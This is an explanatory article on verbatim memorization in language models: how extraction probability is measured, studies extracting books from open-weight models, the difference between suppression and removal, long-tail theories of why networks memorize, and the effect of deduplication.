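# Verbatim memorization in language models: whether post-training can remove it or only pretraining can prevent it

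## What verbatim memorization is and how it is measured

Verbatim memorization is the storage of a training passage in a language model's weights in enough detail that someone can recover the wording exactly or almost exactly. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous collections of web pages, books, news articles and computer code. Most of that text leaves only a general trace in the finished model, but some passages survive word for word. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) recounts an example from the lawsuit that the *New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The complaint set output from OpenAI's GPT-4 beside the newspaper's reporting, and the two matched for hundreds of words with only scattered differences.

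A developer who wants to keep such a passage out of a model can either design the first, long stage of training so that the model never stores it, or try to remove it from the finished model. Changing the finished model usually costs far less than training a new one, and it often appears to work because the model stops producing the passage. However, the passage may still be stored in the weights, which is harder to check.

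### From training text to weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model whose training data includes fairy tales will give "time" a high probability after "once upon a". To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding. Chatbots usually sample instead, so the same prompt can give different answers. One common scheme, top-k sampling, picks randomly from the k most likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

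The probabilities depend on the weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network influence one another. Pretraining sets the weights by running the model over real text and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. This lowers the average of $-\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over all positions $t$ in the text. Learning a rule of grammar and memorizing the third paragraph of a particular news article can both lower this average, because both make the next token easier to predict, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

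Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Post-training turns it into an assistant, typically in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen prompts paired with good answers. In preference training, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the model's weights are adjusted to favor the kind of answer they preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. "Fine-tuning" also refers to any further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data, whether by the developer or a customer.

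All these stages usually adjust the same weights that pretraining set. Removing a memorized passage is a research problem because a model has no list of stored passages from which an engineer could delete it.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

People in the copyright disputes have used "memorization" to mean several different things, which Cooper and Grimmelmann, a computer scientist and a law professor, separate into three terms. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Extraction is the narrower case in which a user deliberately gets the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation is any output of such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it, though the term is most useful for copies that nobody sought.

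Under this definition, memorization is a property of the model's weights, present from the end of training even if nobody ever prompts the model. Extraction and regurgitation happen when someone uses the model. The definition also excludes outputs that resemble training data without copying a particular example. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a generated picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognizable, but the picture copies no particular training image. Similarly, a model can learn enough from a novel to summarize its plot without memorizing a page of it.

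Some people dispute that the copy is in the model. OpenAI replied to the *Times* that the newspaper had probably manipulated its prompts or picked its examples from many attempts. The economist Tyler Cowen went further and compared the model to a toothpick. If you measure exactly the right part of a toothpick and convert the length to binary and then to English, he argued, you can find today's lead article. On this view, the prompt supplies the text. A method that can find copies in anything is no evidence of copies in this model. The objection can be tested, because if the prompt supplies the text, the same kind of prompt should work equally well for text that was never in the training data.

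### The standard test and its 50 tokens

Nobody can read a passage directly off the weights, so researchers mostly measure memorization through extraction. They split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a continuation, give the model the prefix, and let it generate greedily. The extraction succeeds if the output matches the true continuation exactly. Each part is usually 50 tokens long, or about 37 English words.

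The match must be long to rule out coincidence. If a model gives each token of an ordinary sentence a probability of one half, which is high for text it has not memorized, it will produce five given tokens in a row about three times in a hundred, but fifty in a row only about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. Stock phrases make short matches even more likely, which is the central issue in the dispute over five-word matches in fine-tuned models.

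The test works better on base models, which continue text, than on chatbots, which reply to it. A chatbot may therefore score low because of how it answers rather than because it has memorized little.

Greedy decoding can miss memorized text that sampling would reveal. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Meta's Llama 1 13B. Under sampling, the model produces the exact continuation about one time in seven. But choosing the most likely token at each step produces a slightly different text, so the standard test does not detect the memorization.

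### Extraction probability

Hayes, Swanberg, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no outcome with a question about repeated attempts: if a user queries the model $n$ times, how probable is it that the passage comes out at least once? The answer follows from the extraction probability, the chance that a single attempt yields exactly the right words. For a prefix of $a$ tokens and a continuation of 50, it is a product of token probabilities:

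$$p = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+50} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the true next token given all the true tokens before it. One pass of the model over the real passage yields all fifty factors without sampling. This requires only the token probabilities, which anyone can get from an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer publishes.

Take a continuation with $p = 0.001$. The average token probability (the geometric mean) is $0.001^{1/50}$, or about 0.87, so the model is close to certain at nearly every step. A single attempt succeeds one time in a thousand. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$, and to push that below 5 percent takes $n \geq \ln 20 / (-\ln 0.999)$, which is about 3,000 attempts. (A thousand attempts give only a 63 percent chance of one success.)

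The product is also very sensitive to small changes in token probability. If some treatment lowers the average token probability from 0.87 to 0.80, $p$ falls about seventyfold, and it takes some 200,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of producing the passage at least once. A user is then unlikely to ever see the passage, but the model still gives the correct next token a probability of 0.80 at a typical step, far higher than it would for unfamiliar ordinary prose.

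Exact matching also misses copies with a changed comma or a skipped word. Near-verbatim measures allow for a few such differences. They commonly count the fewest tokens that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the output into the original, and accept any output within a set limit. The near-verbatim extraction probability is the sum of the probabilities of all acceptable outputs. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact continuation has a probability of 0.143, and adding two close variants raises the total to 0.358.

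Computing the whole sum is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than $10^{12}$ sequences differ from a given 50-token continuation in at most two positions. Estimating the sum by sampling can take around 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, a decoding method that keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step, and add up the probabilities of the acceptable texts it finds. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the sum and takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

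Counting near-verbatim matches raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages for OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 percent to 2.57 percent. Some passages had an exact extraction probability of zero but a near-verbatim probability above 0.85. This can happen because top-k sampling gives zero probability to any token outside the k most likely. One such token in the true passage makes the probability of the exact passage zero, even if the model assigns high probability to the rest.

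### Whole books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much text models can memorize in this way in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including famous titles, obscure titles, and books by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they slid a 100-token window along the text in steps of ten characters (about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*) and computed the extraction probability of the second half of each window given the first. They counted the second half as extracted if this probability was at least 0.001.

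The researchers also ran the test that the toothpick argument calls for, using the same procedure on Llama models with books published in 2025, after training had ended. For the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no continuation reached a probability of even $10^{-15}$, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* on Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The procedure found only four short passages, all famous quotations that Coates reproduces, such as lines from the King James Bible, which the model could have learned from many other sources. The same prompting finds text only if it was in the training data, so the prompt may start a passage, but the rest comes from the model's weights.

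The results for books that were in the training data vary enormously. Below is the percentage of each book that lies in continuations at or above a given extraction probability, for three models that all had Books3 in their training data:

| Book | Model | p ≥ 0.01 | p ≥ 0.10 | p ≥ 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 1 65B | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
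| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1 65B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| *Sandman Slim* | Pythia 12B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Models memorize little of most books, such as *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. An average over random passages almost completely hides the exceptions: Llama 3.1 70B has memorized only about 0.6 percent of sequences from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Larger models generally memorize more, but models of similar size can also differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B yielded 49.1 percent of the text of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, against 3.9 and 5.8 percent for two models of similar size by DeepSeek and Alibaba. Within the Llama family, newer versions tended to memorize more than older ones. All 14 models date from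 2023 and 2024, so the figures show what is possible but can't replace measurements of current systems.

These results don't show that a model can generate a whole book, because every window starts from 50 tokens of the real text. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time, with the model's own output as context, and added a chapter heading whenever the model ended the text, which it tended to do at the ends of chapters. The output was a near-copy of all 304 pages. It scored 0.992 against the original on a scale where 1 means identical word lists, and most of the differences were minor ones such as spacing, capitals and British spelling. The researchers call this an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

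Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is a more troubling case for anyone trying to show that a model has not memorized a text. About 12.5 percent of the book was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. The weights were identical, so a researcher who had stopped at the customary prefix length would have missed most of the memorized text. Even so, long stretches of Coates's book could not be extracted with prefixes of any length up to 800 tokens.

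### Evidence for suppression, removal and prevention

Suppose a passage's extraction probability falls from 0.5 to near zero after a developer treats the model. This could have happened in at least two ways.

The treatment may have only suppressed the passage, meaning that the model no longer produces it but someone can recover it without teaching it to the model again. To demonstrate suppression, a researcher has to recover the wording by a method that doesn't supply it. The researcher might try a longer prefix, another decoding method, or benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data that does not contain the passage. One clear recovery is enough, provided the same procedure fails on a model whose training data never included the passage. This control checks that the procedure didn't supply the text itself.

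A treatment achieves removal if the model then behaves, even after further training, like one that never had the passage in its data. To test for this, a researcher can compare the treated model with a retrained reference, a second model trained from scratch on the same data minus the passage. The researcher gives both models the same short and long prompts, computes exact and near-verbatim extraction probabilities, and measures again after giving both the same benign fine-tuning. The researcher can also train both models on a fragment of the passage and compare how quickly they begin to produce the rest. If the treated model does so sooner, its weights still contained some information about the passage.

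The target in all these comparisons is the reference model's value, which need not be zero. Phi 4 could continue verses that Coates quotes without having been trained on Coates's book, so a model that fails at those verses after being made to forget the book would also differ from the reference. To claim that a text has been removed is to claim that no method can recover it, so a finite set of tests can make the claim more credible but cannot prove it.

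Prevention means that the design of training kept the passage from ever being in the weights in recoverable form. The best way to check this is to test the base model, before post-training can mask anything, and to compare it with a model trained without the passage. Differential privacy can also support a claim of prevention with a mathematical proof. It limits how much one training record can change the finished model, and this limit holds even against tests that nobody has thought of yet. Even if a model cannot reproduce a document, it may assign slightly higher probabilities to the document's tokens, which membership inference uses to detect that the document was in the training data.

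Low output of a text does not show that it was removed from the model's weights. *Sandman Slim* scores low even in models that received no treatment for memorization, because they hardly memorized it. *Beloved* scores low with short prompts but high with long ones. A passage can fail the exact test and pass the near-verbatim one, or fail under greedy decoding and appear in one of every seven samples. A company can also leave the weights unchanged and add a filter that refuses certain prompts or checks outputs against a database of protected works, as Cooper and Grimmelmann point out. Successful extraction is strong evidence that the text is in the weights, but a failure mostly reflects how the extraction was attempted.

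The difference matters to people with a claim against a model. Someone who exercises a right to have personal data erased, as European law grants, gains little from suppression if the address or medical detail is still in weights that others can download and probe. In copyright, two courts reached opposite results within a week in November 2025. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that nine song lyrics memorized in GPT-4 and GPT-4o were reproductions in the models themselves, even if they exist there only as scattered parameters. It also issued separate orders against the copies in the models and the copies in the outputs, so an output filter could satisfy only the second. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability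 AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion "do not store an infringing copy", as quoted by IRIS, a European legal newsletter. But Getty had never alleged stored copies, and the judge noted that there was no evidence of any Getty work having been memorized, so the ruling offers little guidance on a model that has memorized something. Getty had also dropped its claim about outputs once Stability blocked the prompts in question, so suppression was enough to end that claim. Both judgments went to appeal. US courts have not yet decided the point, but *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) predicts a functional rule, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. A developer might then meet the law by suppression alone, with the text still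 in the weights.

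## Why networks memorize rare examples

Neural networks fit nearly all of their training examples, including mislabeled and atypical ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that networks typically get 95 to 100 percent of their training examples right even when they get only 50 to 80 percent of new ones right. When researchers gave a large photo collection completely random labels, the same training methods still fitted more than 90 percent of them, which is possible only through memorization. According to the textbook account of machine learning, a good training algorithm should learn the general pattern and ignore mislabeled and atypical examples, because fitting them does not improve accuracy on new cases. If models have no use for the examples they memorize, developers would lose little by preventing memorization.

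Feldman argues that memorizing rare examples improves accuracy, and that no training algorithm can reliably pick out the ones worth memorizing. If so, preventing memorization would reduce accuracy. However, the argument is about memorizing labels, which contain much less information than passages of text.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman's theory concerns classifiers, models that assign a label to an input, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. Take a training algorithm $A$ and a training set $S$ whose $i$-th example is an input $x_i$ with the label $y_i$. Train many models $h$ on all of $S$ (they differ because training involves random choices), train many more with only that example left out, and compare how often the models give $x_i$ its label:

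$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

If models trained with the example get its label right 95 percent of the time, and models trained without it do so 10 percent of the time, the score is 0.85. An ordinary photograph of a robin scores near zero, because models can label it from the other robins in the data. A high score means the models learned the label from the example itself.

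Pictures with the same label fall into many smaller groups. "Bird", for example, covers hundreds of species, each photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these groups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Many groups will therefore appear exactly once in a training set of $n$ examples. A network often can't label pictures from a group it has never seen, but one example may be enough, so memorizing the label of a singleton (the only example of its group) can help the network label other members of that group later. If the group makes up about $1/n$ of future cases, memorizing its one example adds about $1/n$ to accuracy. If the singleton is an outlier and practically nothing like it will appear again, memorizing it adds almost nothing. Both kinds appear once in training, so an algorithm can't use the data to distinguish them,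 and it has to memorize both to benefit from the useful ones.

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 training examples are each the only example of their group, and that each of these groups makes up, on average, 0.5/10,000 of test cases. Together the groups account for 2,000 × 0.5/10,000, or 10 percent, of test cases, so a model that gets them all wrong loses about 10 points of accuracy. That average might come from 1,000 groups that each make up 1/10,000 of test cases and 1,000 groups that never appear in the test cases. An algorithm that could identify the groups that never appear could skip their examples without losing accuracy, but one that can't, and skips half of the 2,000 at random, loses about 5 points.

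Feldman's theorem makes this general. Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of a randomly chosen group, and let $\tau_1$ be the expected frequency of a group that appeared exactly once in training:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

The term $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance that a group of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once, so $\tau_1$ is an average of $\alpha$ weighted by that chance. Any algorithm's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus $\tau_1$ times the expected number of singletons that its model mislabels. Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common group has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, each mislabeled singleton adds about $0.47/n$ to the expected error. Singletons make up about 17 percent of the data,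 so with ten classes, an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error, which is about 15 percent.

How much error a model adds by not memorizing singletons depends on the shape of the tail. If every group is either common or far rarer than $1/n$, a training set can still be full of singletons, but ignoring them adds almost no error. Wrong labels reduce the benefit of memorizing but don't necessarily remove it. Feldman multiplies the added error by the margin by which the given label is more likely to be correct than any other, so a singleton with a doubtful label is still worth fitting if that label is the best guess available. If one robin is mislabeled among thousands labeled correctly, the others provide evidence of the mistake, and memorizing the wrong label can do harm.

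Feldman's theorem also assumes that a model that labels a singleton correctly tends to extend that label to the rest of the singleton's group. Otherwise, labeling the training photograph correctly would hardly improve accuracy on new cases, because that exact photograph will almost never come up again. The assumption is plausible for networks, which generally treat similar inputs alike, but it matters a great deal for text, where similar passages need not continue with the same words.

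Limiting memorization lowers accuracy most where data are scarce. In one of Feldman's calculations, with ten classes and 5,000 groups, capping the memorization score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. If a training set mixes a well-covered population with a thinly covered one, the thinly covered one loses more than twice as much accuracy. This is one reason differentially private training, which imposes such a limit, tends to lower accuracy.

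### Tests on photographs and sentences

The theory assumes a distribution of group frequencies that nobody can observe directly in a real dataset, so Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested its predictions instead in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, giving each network a random 70 percent of the training data. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs even for a dataset of 50,000. About 1,400 of the networks trained on any given photograph and about 600 did not, so the same 2,000 networks provided an estimate of the effect of leaving out each photograph.

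About 32 percent of the training photographs had memorization estimates of at least 0.3. The photographs with high estimates looked like a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled pictures, as the theory predicts. Training without that 32 percent lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when a random set of the same size was removed.

A difference of 0.8 points is modest, and the comparison is imperfect. Deleting a photograph removes everything a network could learn from it, not only its label, so the difference might arise because unusual photographs are more informative. The random set also contained about a third of the memorized photographs, and the memorized set contained mislabeled ones that may lower a network's accuracy.

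Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorized training photograph and a test photograph with the same label, where training on the first raised networks' accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test photographs, or 2.92 percent of the test set. For 1,298 of these test photographs, only one training photograph had an effect that large. On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection of tiny pictures, they removed all the training pictures in such pairs and retrained. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Accuracy on the test pictures from the pairs fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. This is good evidence that single examples support accuracy on the small groups they belong to. However, the strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken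 in one session, so memorizing helped partly because the test set repeated the training set. More than 80 percent of the pairs had weaker effects, mostly between pictures that looked alike but came from different sources.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran a similar test on three language tasks: judging whether a sentence from a movie review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. They estimated mathematically how a model's confidence in an example's label would change if that example counted slightly less in training, which avoided retraining thousands of models. On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples hurt test accuracy markedly more than removing random ones. The memorized reviews were also atypical. In the most memorized tenth of the negative reviews, 35.8 percent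 of the phrases were positive, compared with 23.2 percent in all negative reviews and 14.9 percent in the least memorized tenth. The two-word review "A mess" had a memorization score of zero. The long-tail pattern therefore appears in language as well as in photographs, but the models in this study only chose labels and never had to reproduce a sentence.

In another experiment, Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and estimated memorization again by retraining only that layer on random subsets of the data. Only 38 training pictures had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The memorization was already in the frozen layers, which had been trained on every picture, so replacing the last layer would not have removed it.

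### What an accurate model has to store

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that on some tasks, every sufficiently accurate model must contain most of the information in many of its training examples, including details that are irrelevant to the task. This is far more information than the labels alone. Choosing one of ten labels takes about 3.3 bits, while a photograph or a paragraph contains hundreds or thousands.

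To state this precisely, they imagine an observer who knows the distribution $P$ that generates the data, and so knows everything about the task, but has not seen the training set $X$. The observer then inspects the trained model $M$. Brown and colleagues measure how much this tells the observer about the training set, using conditional mutual information:

$$I(X;M \mid P) = H(X \mid P) - H(X \mid M,P)$$

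Here $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. General knowledge adds nothing to $I(X;M \mid P)$, because the observer already has it. For a training set of $n$ examples with $d$ bits each, Brown and colleagues describe tasks on which any near-optimal algorithm produces a model with $I(X;M \mid P) = \Omega(nd)$, which is at least a fixed fraction of the bits in the data. In *What must machine learning models memorize?*, Brown compares the irrelevant details to *Harry Potter*, which many English speakers have never read.

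One of these tasks is a simplified version of language modeling. Each group has its own reference string of $d$ random bits. A training example gives the name of the group, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Random errors may flip some of the bits, like typos. At test time the model gets a newly sampled beginning from one of the groups and must predict the next bit.

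Suppose a group appeared only once in training. The test can stop at any point in the string, so the model may have to predict any bit, and because the string is random, the earlier bits don't help predict the later ones. The model therefore has to store every bit it saw. With only one copy, it can't tell the typos from the correct bits, so it stores the typos too. The observer, who already knows the true strings, learns these typos from the model.

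For a single group without typos, the bound is

$$I(X;M) \geq \frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1-h(2\epsilon)\bigr)$$

where $(d+1)/2$ is the average number of bits in the example, $\epsilon$ is how far the error rate may exceed the lowest possible one, and $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. With $d = 999$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the example contains 500 bits on average and the model must hold about 430 of them.

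The theorem applies to every training algorithm and every type of model, but it depends on three assumptions about the task. The algorithm must not know $P$ in advance, since otherwise it could ignore the data and write down the best model. The groups must be independent, so that examples from one give no information about another. The training set must also be small enough for many groups to appear only once. If there are as many examples as equally common groups, about 37 percent of the examples are singletons. With many more examples, both the singletons and the bound disappear. Brown and colleagues call the independence assumption a significant simplification for natural language and expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it.

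### How more examples reduce the need

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) analyzes what happens when each group has a few examples, since a bound that vanishes once every group has two would be of little use for real data. In the paper's basic task, a model gets $n$ examples from one cluster of points and must decide whether a new point belongs to it. The cluster has a hidden center with $d$ coordinates, and each example is a faint copy of the center with noise added. Two members of the cluster resemble each other only slightly in any one coordinate, but the resemblance adds up over thousands of coordinates, so even a single example allows accurate classification if the model stores nearly all of it.

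The proof starts from the requirement that, to classify a new point well, the model must contain at least on the order of one bit of information about it. This information must come from the training examples, which are only weakly related to the new point, so each bit the model holds about the examples yields at most about $n/d$ of a bit about the new point. The model must therefore hold at least on the order of $d/n$ bits about its training examples, and Feldman and colleagues show that most of this is noise rather than information about the center. For $n$ up to about $\sqrt{d}$, a simple algorithm achieves this minimum, apart from logarithmic factors. It averages the examples, which cancels some of the noise, and keeps only as many coordinates of the average as it needs.

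The need to memorize can also fall much faster as examples are added. In another task, from Brown and colleagues, every member of a cluster shares a small set of fixed features, and all its other features are random. No algorithm can tell from one example which features are fixed, but with two it can rule out every feature on which they differ, about half of the random ones. More examples rule out more, and the requirement with $n$ examples is roughly $d/4^n$. For $d = 10{,}000$, ignoring constant factors, going from one example to five reduces the requirement from 10,000 bits to 2,000 in the averaging task, but from 2,500 bits to about 10 in this one.

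Both tasks concern a single cluster. With $k$ equally common clusters and about $k \log k$ examples, clusters with only one example are unlikely, but each cluster still has only about $\log k$ examples. Feldman and colleagues show that in the averaging task, the total amount that must be memorized is still close to the size of the whole dataset, up to logarithmic factors. The need to memorize therefore declines gradually as the dataset grows.

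They connect this to language models by arguing that predicting the next token is a classification problem and that networks represent contexts with similar meanings close together, so text also forms clusters with a long tail. Nobody has shown that real text follows the particular distributions in the theorems, so the connection is a reason to take the theorems seriously but doesn't measure what any language model must store.

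### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit on how much a model can memorize. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each string carries 704. Because the strings contain no patterns, a model can predict them only by memorizing them. If the trained model assigns a token probability $p$, encoding that token takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the reduction from 11 bits measures how much the model has stored.

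As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Raising weight precision from 16 to 32 bits increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not produce the weights that store the most.

If the figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. Suppose memorizing a 50-token passage takes 150 bits, or 3 bits per token beyond what the model can predict from its general knowledge of English. The model would have room for fewer than 200 million of its 300 billion passages, even if its weights held nothing else, so it can't memorize most of its training data word for word. But a novel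 of 100,000 tokens would need only 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the capacity, so the limit doesn't rule out memorizing any particular book.

### From theorems to recited passages

The long-tail theory explains why a language model would memorize some tokens in a passage, but not necessarily all of them. For a language model, the label is the next token, so a model that has memorized the right label at fifty successive positions has memorized the passage. The theory gives a reason to fit a token only if similar contexts will later continue with the same token. In a sentence about where someone was born, the name of the town meets this condition, but the choice of "was born in" over "came from" meets it only if other writers copy the sentence.

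A model's weights can hold information about a text without making its exact wording recoverable. Brown and colleagues caution that their bounds do not directly show whether anyone could feasibly recover the training data. In one setting, however, simple attacks did recover it, reconstructing on average over 97 percent of the bits of the singletons from classifiers trained on synthetic data from the task with fixed features. Exact recall of text is more demanding, because the extraction probability of a passage is $2^{-r}$, where $r$ is the number of bits by which the model falls short of certainty about the wording. The tests on whole books used a threshold of 0.001, which allows $r$ to be at most about 10, so a model would have to supply 140 of the 150 bits in the passage above. If it supplied 100, its chance of producing the passage in one attempt would be about one in $10^{15}$, even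 though it held most of the information. Even in the string-prediction task, a model that holds 430 of 500 bits may be 70 bits short.

Morris and colleagues observed this gap between information and recall in models trained on carefully deduplicated web text. With very small training sets, the models completed every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the sets grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for unseen text, so the remaining successes came from predictable text rather than memorization. In some models, the extraction rate was zero even though a membership inference test scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, so the weights still held a detectable trace of individual training sequences but not enough to reproduce them.

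The passages that models recite best are often common ones, from books like *1984* rather than *Sandman Slim*. The theories of rare examples don't explain this, and their definitions mostly exclude such text. If a passage occurs a thousand times in the training data, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy's memorization score is near zero under Feldman's definition. Brown and colleagues' observer, who knows the distribution, already knows that the passage is widely circulated and learns little from finding it in the model. In their terms, reciting a famous opening line shows knowledge of the language as people write it, though a court looking for copies of a protected book would see it differently.

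Models therefore have at least two reasons to memorize. Repetition makes exact wording worth learning because the same words will come up again, and it probably accounts for most of the long passages that people have extracted. Rarity makes it useful to retain information about single examples, but models trained on large deduplicated datasets seldom seem to retain enough to recite a passage. The theorems are therefore a weak objection to preventing verbatim recall, but a stronger one to any method that limits everything a model can learn from a single example. Even then, they apply only to models that must come close to the lowest possible error on data like their training data, and a developer may well accept more errors on rare cases.

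### Keeping a rare fact without its wording

Ideally a model would learn a fact from an obscure web page without memorizing the page's wording. Storing a date of birth within a given century takes about 15 bits, and the sentence around it might take another 100. A model that stored only the date could answer a question about it but would have almost no chance of reproducing the sentence.

In the task with fixed features, a model can separate relevant from irrelevant details once it has several examples to compare. It can do the same with text when several pages state a fact in different words. This is harder when a fact appears only once. Brown and colleagues' argument requires that the algorithm can't tell which parts of an example are useful, and their independent groups guarantee this because nothing learned from one group applies to another. But a model trained on millions of biographies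 has ample evidence that birth dates matter to later text and that the surrounding phrases are interchangeable. The theorems therefore don't rule out keeping the fact and losing the wording, but they don't show that ordinary pretraining does this either. The pretraining loss weights every token equally, whether it belongs to the date or to the phrasing.

Some content, such as a poem, a password or a phone number, has no paraphrase that preserves what matters about it. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to store, and a model that can produce it on request has memorized it verbatim.

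## Repeated text and what deduplication achieves

A web crawl contains a lot of repeated text. News sites carry the same agency story, programmers paste the same license into their code, and travel companies fill thousands of pages from one template. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that one 61-word sentence about wedding design appears 61,036 times in C4, a collection of 360 million web documents used to train language models. C4 contained these copies even though its creators had already removed repeated paragraphs.

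Training on each copy of a passage shifts the model's weights toward the same wording. Deduplication, the deletion of extra copies before training, is therefore the most obvious way to prevent verbatim memorization. Many developers already do it because training on a smaller dataset is cheaper. How much memorization it prevents depends on how strongly memorization increases with the number of copies, and on how many copies the software finds.

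### Copies, model size and prompt length

The standard measurements are several years old and come from small models. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo family, which ranges from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and was trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. A random sample of the Pile would include hardly any heavily repeated passages, so they sampled by number of copies. They took 1,000 passages that occur 6 to 8 times, 1,000 that occur 724 to 861 times, and 1,000 from each range in between, at lengths of up to 500 tokens. They ran the standard extraction test on the last 50 tokens of each passage, with the rest of the passage as the prompt.

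The share of extractable passages grew log-linearly with the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt, so each doubling of any of these added about the same number of percentage points. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample, or about 6 points per doubling. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65 percent from 450. This effect of prompt length is why *Beloved* looked barely memorized with short prompts. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model, given 150 tokens of context, completed 53.6 percent of those with 100 copies.

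These percentages come from a sample deliberately skewed toward repeated text. For ordinary passages of 1,000 tokens, the largest model produced the last 50 tokens about 7 percent of the time. Some of those matches were predictable text, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1 percent of the Pile was extractable because the model had memorized it.

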